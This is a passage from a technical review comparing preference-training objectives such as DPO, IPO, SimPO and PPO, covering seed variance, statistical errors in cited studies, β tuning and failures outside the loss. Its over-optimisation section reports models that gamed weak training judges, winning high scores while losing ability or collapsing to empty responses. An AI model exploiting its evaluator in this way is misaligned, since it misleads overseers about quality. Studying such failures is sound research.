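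The results therefore don't show that the losses are equivalent. Eleven of the 19 alternatives had a higher average score than DPO. Four of the top six (ORPO, DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and CPO) contain a term that directly rewards making the preferred response more probable, which fits the idea that likelihood displacement hurts performance in math. But this grouping was chosen after seeing the scores, so it is only weak evidence for that idea.

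Li also ranks design decisions by their effect, with model size at about 50 points and the loss function at about 1. The study's own results don't support the figure for the loss function. At 1.5B, the gap between DPO, IPO and KTO was 1.2 points before the bug fix but 3.2 points afterwards, and at 7B the four preference objectives differed by up to 5.6 points.

Another limitation is that Li used each loss's published default settings instead of tuning them, arguing that most developers would do the same. The study therefore doesn't show how the losses compare at their best. However, the β listed for SimPO isn't the published default, so the one significant result may be due more to β than to SimPO.

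It is also unclear what the standard deviations across the five seeds measure. Li writes that the sampler bug caused 12 of the 20 losses to end training with byte-identical loss values across all five seeds. Identical training should produce identical models, and these should get identical scores because the test always picks the model's most probable next token. Yet the results list a standard deviation of at least 0.60 points for every loss. Some of the scores may come from later runs, or something in the testing may have varied. The p-values are also uncertain until this is resolved.

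Li describes training with three losses, including Cal-DPO, as "pathological", in Cal-DPO's case because the loss ended between 10 and 45. But Cal-DPO's formula gives a starting loss of about 50.7 when β = 0.1, so a final value in that range would mean the loss had fallen and training was working. Loss values can't be compared across objectives, and a large value isn't a sign of instability.

### Seed spreads in an 8B model

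Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of seeds in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a study on choosing which responses to label. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with LoRA on UltraFeedback and shuffled the data differently for each seed. The table gives standard deviations over five runs, in percentage points. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average score |
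|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, five seeds | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| DPO, one seed run five times | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| IPO, five seeds | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| SimPO, five seeds | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

DPO's spread on GSM8K was less than a quarter of the 2.27-point spread in Li's five-seed runs. One likely reason is that training changed these models less than Li's. The 8B model already scored 75.8% on GSM8K and gained only 3.9 points from DPO on general chat data, while Li's 1.5B model gained about 18 points from training on problems like those in the test.

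Scores varied about as much between runs with the same seed as between runs with different seeds. When several GPUs share the work, the order in which they add numbers can differ from run to run, which can change how the results are rounded. These tiny differences grow during training, so fixing the seed doesn't guarantee a repeatable score.

SimPO varied more than IPO on GSM8K, as it did in Li's runs, but the two were equally variable on AlpacaEval 2, where both varied six times as much as DPO. They also changed the model far more, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score by 30.4 points with IPO and 27.3 with SimPO, compared with 2.8 with DPO. DPO's spread was the largest of the three relative to its gain, so it may have looked more stable simply because it changed the model less.

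Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 0.8 points in the average score as significant. That threshold is reasonable for single DPO runs with a spread of 0.3 points. By the same reasoning, single IPO runs would have to differ by about 3 points, and single SimPO runs by about 4, for the difference to be significant.

Their headline scores also look high by chance. They propose two methods that pair responses with a large predicted gap in quality, and their main results show average gains of 12.7 and 12.0 points. When they repeated the selection of pairs with five seeds, the average gains were 11.4 and 10.1 points, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both methods still clearly beat random pairing, which gained 4.6 points.

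Runs with the same average can also differ on parts of a test. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can work out a sequence of up to six events from indirect observations, reports two seeds each for SimPO and KTO on Qwen3.5-9B. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall, but 57% and 55% on four-event sequences. The KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on four-event sequences. SimPO's lead over KTO is much larger than the difference between seeds for either method, though two runs per method give only a rough idea of the spread.

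Seeds affect what models say as well as how well they perform. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers ran five training pipelines on three models with three seeds each, and measured how often the models agreed with Democratic positions. The score's typical spread between seeds was 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and pipeline. Adding DPO generally reduced this spread. This is evidence for DPO's stability, but it concerns political leanings rather than accuracy.

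### Two sources of error

Seed spread and the test's sampling error both add to the uncertainty of a score. If p is the share of correct answers, N the number of questions, n the number of training runs and σ the spread between runs, the variance of an average score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

More training runs reduce only the first term, while a longer test mainly reduces the second. For Li's DPO runs with the 1.5B model, the first term corresponds to an error of 1.0 point and the second to 1.4 points.

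Either seed variation or sampling error on the test can be the larger source of noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek, using SFT and not preference pairs. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured, and well above the ±3.4 points of sampling error on their 1,000-question test. They had built five more training datasets before repeating a run. If they had stopped after the first and third seeds, which differed by 0.2 points, they would have concluded that the seed didn't matter. By their calculation, detecting a 3.2-point effect with that much variation would take about 40 seeds per method.

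*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) introduces CU-DPO, which builds preference pairs from graded scores for each solution instead of right-or-wrong labels. The paper compares CU-DPO with ordinary DPO on seven models and three math tests, with three seeds each. CU-DPO led by about 4 to 6 points in every comparison, and the spread between seeds was only 0.3 to 0.5 points. But each test had just 150 problems, so a 4.5-point lead amounts to about seven problems, and a score of 65% has a sampling error of 3.9 points, roughly ten times the seed spread.

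The statistics in that paper also contain errors. Mohsin and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for all 21 comparisons, based on t-statistics between 14.6 and 18.6. With three pairs of runs, those t-statistics give p-values of about 0.003 to 0.005, all above the corrected significance threshold of 0.0024. The scores also don't match the description of the tests. The paper reports that the untrained DeepSeek-R1 model scored 64.2% in one deterministic pass over 150 problems, but the closest possible scores are 64.0% and 64.7%. CU-DPO may well be better than DPO, since it led in every comparison, but the small variation between seeds is weak evidence that preference training is stable.

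### What a sound comparison reports

Good reporting first shows that changing the seed had an effect. A list of individual scores would have made Li's bug obvious, and a mean with "±0.0" beside it should prompt a search for the cause. The list also shows whether a large spread comes from variation across all the runs or from one failed run, as in the Greek experiment.

Comparing two methods within each seed makes a difference between them easier to detect. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen3-4B model to describe its own internal activations in words, first with SFT and then with DPO, using five seeds. They subtracted the SFT score from the DPO score within each seed, which cancels differences in quality between the SFT models. DPO raised the score for getting the gist right by 0.089 on average, and the standard deviation of the five differences was only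 0.010.

Pairing by question helps for the same reason. If two models each score about 50% on separate tests of 1,319 problems, the length of GSM8K, the difference between their scores has a sampling error of 1.9 points. If they answer the same problems and on 20% of them exactly one model is right, the error falls to 1.2 points.

A confidence interval for the difference is more useful than just reporting whether the difference is significant, especially when researchers want to claim that two objectives are equally good. ORPO's interval of −2 to +10 points is too wide to support that claim, though an interval from −0.5 to +0.5 would be narrow enough.

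The number of seeds should depend on the spread of scores between seeds. Five seeds per objective give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference in a single comparison if the spread is 0.5 points, as Melikidze and colleagues measured for DPO on GSM8K. At the 3.6-point spread of IPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, the difference would have to be about 7 points for the same chance of detection, and few gaps between objectives on that benchmark are that large.

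## How much depends on tuning and on where the responses come from?

Differences of a few points between objectives take many runs to detect, and developers can often gain more by changing the settings or the responses. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company chose the objective, settings and responses for SmolLM3, which can either answer directly or reason at length first.

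### Settings for SmolLM3

Hugging Face compared several losses on the same data, training for one epoch from an SFT model. For direct answers, the pairs came from a Tülu 3 dataset about following precise instructions. For long reasoning, Qwen3 32B generated the preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the same models that Olmo 3's developers used.

APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 points over the SFT model. It also had the best overall results on tests of other skills, so Hugging Face used it for the remaining experiments. The IFEval gain doesn't show whether APO-zero beats DPO. Many of the training pairs taught the skill that IFEval measures, so training on them with other losses could also raise the score a lot.

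Hugging Face then varied one setting at a time:

| Setting | Range tested | Value used or preferred | Where results got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | long reasoning, at rates above about a tenth of the SFT rate |
| β | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.1 | below 0.1, where the model did worse than after SFT |
| Number of pairs | 2,000 to 340,000 | 169,000 | long reasoning, beyond 100,000 pairs |

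The SFT learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵. For direct answers, a preference-tuning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did best, but mostly because of one coding benchmark, so Hugging Face chose a lower rate. It recommends trying rates 5 to 20 times below the SFT rate. The number of preference pairs mattered less than the learning rate, and training on even a small dataset improved on the SFT model.

These values don't transfer reliably to other models. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best β for APO-zero on their 8B model was well below the values that harmed SmolLM3, perhaps because their lower learning rate also limited how much training could change the model.

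### Which way β works

In DPO's derivation, β multiplies the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a higher β keeps the model closer to it. Hugging Face incorrectly writes that a lower β keeps the model closer to the reference and a higher β lets it match the preference data more closely.

A simple case that Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) solve exactly in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* makes the direction clear. The model's response is a number drawn from a bell curve, and the reward falls with the squared distance from the ideal answer. The centre of the best model's curve is a weighted average of the reference model's centre and the ideal answer, and the weight on the reference is

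$$\gamma=\frac{\beta}{\beta+2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}$$

where σ_ref is the width of the reference model's curve. With a width of 1, the reference gets a weight of 0.5% for β = 0.01, 5% for β = 0.1 and 33% for β = 1.

APO-zero uses the same β-scaled log-ratios. Its gradient on a response falls to half its maximum when the log-ratio reaches about 176 with β = 0.01, 18 with β = 0.1 and 1.8 with β = 0.99. A low β therefore lets training move the model much further from the reference model.

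β also multiplies the gradient, so with a very simple optimiser a higher β could move the model faster at the start. But AdamW, which Hugging Face calls the default for this stage, rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients, and this largely cancels the effect.

Hugging Face's measurements suggest that SmolLM3 did worse than the SFT model when β was too low to hold it near the reference. The company draws the opposite conclusion, that matching the preference data helped more than staying near the reference. For the same reason, the warning that high values of β may erase skills learned in SFT should apply to low values.

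### Over-optimisation

Researchers call it over-optimisation when training first improves a model and then makes it worse as it moves further from the reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in RLHF. They used one reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and then optimised a language model against the second. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality followed the formula

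$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is twice b, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 7.4, and the whole gain is gone by 54.6.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was low, the models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse during the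 rest of a single epoch.

IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and its win rate fell less, which supports Azar and colleagues' claim that its fixed target gives better control. The 1B model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the 6.9B model's fell little or not at all with IPO. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts and has a sampling error of about 3 points, but the pattern recurred across objectives and model sizes.

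The decline is hard to detect from a training log. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Adding Park and colleagues' length penalty didn't prevent the decline, so longer responses don't fully explain it.

Newer models also over-optimise. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained several models with online DPO, which collects new responses from the model as it learns and has a judge label them. The table shows Qwen3 1.7B after training on harmlessness data with four judges. Each win rate is against the SFT model, as scored by the judge used in training, and the last column is the average change on seven standard benchmarks.

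| Judge | Win rate | Change in benchmark accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small reward model | 97.9% | −5.3 |
| Beaver, a safety-trained reward model | 60.2% | 0.0 |
| Skywork, a stronger reward model | 60.9% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | +0.5 |

The weakest judge gave the highest win rate to a model that had lost general ability. In one Gemma 2B run with Beaver as the judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps, yet the win rate rose above 70%. Fresh responses therefore don't prevent over-optimisation if the judge is poor, and the training judge's win rate can be high even when the model has completely collapsed.

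### A failure outside the loss

DPO can also fail because of a part of the training setup unrelated to preferences. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to six of them. The model uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for any one token.

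Training adds a bias to each expert's routing score and adjusts it after every step to keep a few experts from processing most of the tokens. A small loss term also encourages even use of the experts. Liu and colleagues left this load balancing on when they ran DPO with Olmo 3's reasoning pairs. The loss converged, but the model scored lower on benchmarks than it had after SFT. The same recipe caused no such problem in a dense model, which has no router.

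Routing turned out to have changed far more than it should have:

| Load balancing during DPO | Tokens whose top expert changed | Overlap with the SFT model's six experts |
|---|---|---|
| On | 54% | 0.42 |
| Off | 5% | 0.94 |

The overlap is the number of experts in both sets of six divided by the number in at least one. DPO improved response quality without harming reasoning when load balancing was off.

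Liu and colleagues note that they set up load balancing for much higher learning rates. The DPO rate was 8 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁴ in SFT, but the bias update rate stayed at 0.001. If each update moves a bias by that amount, the roughly 440 steps of DPO could move it by up to 0.44 while the model's weights barely change. The experts then receive tokens unlike those they were trained on, and the weights change too slowly to adapt. Anyone who compared objectives on this model without checking the router could easily have blamed DPO's loss.

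### What a loss on fixed pairs can't see

RLHF scores responses that the model writes during training, whereas DPO normally sees only the responses in its dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show what can go wrong with three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B 50% each and never produces C, and the only label prefers A to B. If a and b are the trained model's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

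$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not. A model that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore achieves the minimum loss, even though nobody has judged C.

The RLHF objective rules this out, because its KL penalty becomes infinite if the model can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model. Real reference models give almost every response some tiny probability. If the probability of C were one in a million, the 10–90 model would have a KL divergence of about 12. RLHF multiplies this divergence by β and subtracts it from the reward, while DPO never calculates it.

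Kim and colleagues prove that the loss has this freedom for any prompt with some responses missing from the dataset. This freedom also allows likelihood displacement.

Reinforcement learning can correct such a mistake because it evaluates responses that the loss ignores. If C becomes more probable, the model soon produces it in training, and C then gets a reward and counts towards the KL penalty. But the reward model may never have seen anything like C and may wrongly give it a high score.

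### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the latest model generates new responses, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and another round of training begins. The dialogue and safety results are for Llama 2 7B and the programming results are for Code Llama 34B.

| Method | Dialogue, reward-model score | Safe responses | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
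|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 52.1% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems. The APPS score is the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContests score is the share solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts. PPO did best on everything except safety, where iterative DPO matched it but gave less helpful answers.

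PPO's lead depended on careful tuning. In its basic form, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than the SFT model or iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues raised this to 44.4% by normalising the reward signal, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one. DPO's score of zero on CodeContests looks like the result of a failed run, since the model wrote many meaningless snippets of code. The results show that well-tuned PPO can beat DPO by a wide margin on programming, but a developer who used PPO's basic settings would have concluded the opposite on APPS.

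Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference on general tasks. They trained Tülu 2 13B on five datasets with both DPO and PPO and averaged 11 benchmarks by category. PPO scored higher with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

Both studies changed the loss and the source of the responses together. Iterative DPO comes closer to separating their effects, because it keeps DPO's loss but uses fresh responses. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, it closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. Some of that gain may come from the new labels rather than the new responses.

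These comparisons used models from 2023, but Li's more recent runs fit the same pattern. In those runs, a form of online reinforcement learning scored highest on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters.

### Fresh responses

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of new responses on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They trained a baseline with DPO on UltraFeedback. For a second model, they replaced the preferred responses with the best of several responses from the SFT model, as chosen by a reward model. For a third, they sampled new preferred responses from the second model and trained it further on them.

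The second model won 52.7% of comparisons with the baseline. The third won 52.1% against the second and 58.6% against the baseline. If the comparisons followed a Bradley-Terry model, the two smaller leads would give the third model a win rate of only 54.8% against the baseline, so at least one of the three figures is probably off by a few points. Two rounds seem to help, but the third model also had twice as many rounds of training.

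Since labels cost money, developers might label only the most informative of the new responses. Oh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own DPO scores. The method gave no consistent advantage in win rate. With GPT-5 mini as the judge on harmlessness, random selection had a higher win rate for all three models, by 3 to 19 points, though the method preserved slightly more general ability. Each cycle of selecting pairs and training took 181 seconds with the method and 9 seconds with random selection.

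Selection did help when training was close to collapse. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma 2B lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three seeds. One collapsed run and two stable ones would produce roughly these figures. With selected pairs, the average change was +0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A better judge also prevented the collapse and took much less computing time than selection.

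Oh and colleagues tested only one way of choosing pairs. Melikidze and colleagues chose pairs with a large gap in quality, and their methods clearly beat random pairing. New responses from one model may be too alike for selection to make much difference.

### When the mix of pairs changes the answer

Even with unlimited, correctly labelled data, DPO's result can depend on how often each pair of responses appears. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) note in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO's derivation assumes a model that can represent any set of probabilities. Real models have a limited number of parameters, so changing one response's probability changes others too. The true rewards may therefore not match any set of scores the model can produce, in which case statisticians call the estimator misspecified.

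DPO then settles for the closest scores it can reach:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

Here ℛ is the set of scores the model can produce, p* is the true chance that y beats y′, p_r is the chance implied by the scores r, and n is the number of times the pair appears. If the true rewards are in ℛ, up to a constant for each prompt, the counts don't matter. If they aren't, DPO fits the common pairs well by fitting the rare ones less well.

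In Gopalan and colleagues' example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. The table shows the result of DPO with β = 1.

| Pairs in the data | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
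| Only A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Only A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

When the data compare only A with C, DPO learns correctly that A is better than C. But raising the probability of A lowers the probability of B, the best response, and the average reward falls below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward model would always shift probability towards B, because it optimizes the average reward of everything the model produces.

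Training raises the probability of the preferred response in the data, as intended, so the example isn't a case of likelihood displacement. A single set of rewards also explains every label, unlike in Shirali and colleagues' example, where the mix of alternatives mattered because annotators wanted different things.

A language model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than a model with one parameter, so how large this problem is in practice remains an open question. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's score to account for whatever the model can't represent. A penalty makes these numbers less likely to replace what the model itself could learn.

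After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's lead over DPO was smaller when the model was trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, at 52.0% against 46.6%. These results don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower accuracy, because the free number AuxDPO adds for each response can also compensate for wrong labels.

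### Where the objective ranks

The best direct comparison of data with algorithms comes from Ivison and colleagues, who also trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 14 datasets. The model's average score was 56.8 before DPO and between 51.5 and 61.0 after it, depending on the dataset. The two lowest scores came from training on Chatbot Arena conversations, which made the model much less safe. Without those two, the scores still span 4.8 points, about seven times the average difference between DPO and PPO. Averaging UltraFeedback's ratings of separate qualities, instead of using its single overall rating, added 0.7 points, as much as switching from DPO to PPO did on average.

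Hyperparameter settings can also matter more than the choice of loss. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' study, tuning β improved ASFT by far more than the gap between the best and worst tuned pairwise objectives. Using fresh responses can probably matter more than the loss too. The benefit ranges from a few points in chat to a large improvement in programming, where tests can check the new responses.

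On current evidence, the choice among well-tuned pairwise losses therefore matters least of the four factors, although no study has varied all four together. The choice matters more when the objective doesn't suit the data, as when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used APO-down on the CLAIR pairs.
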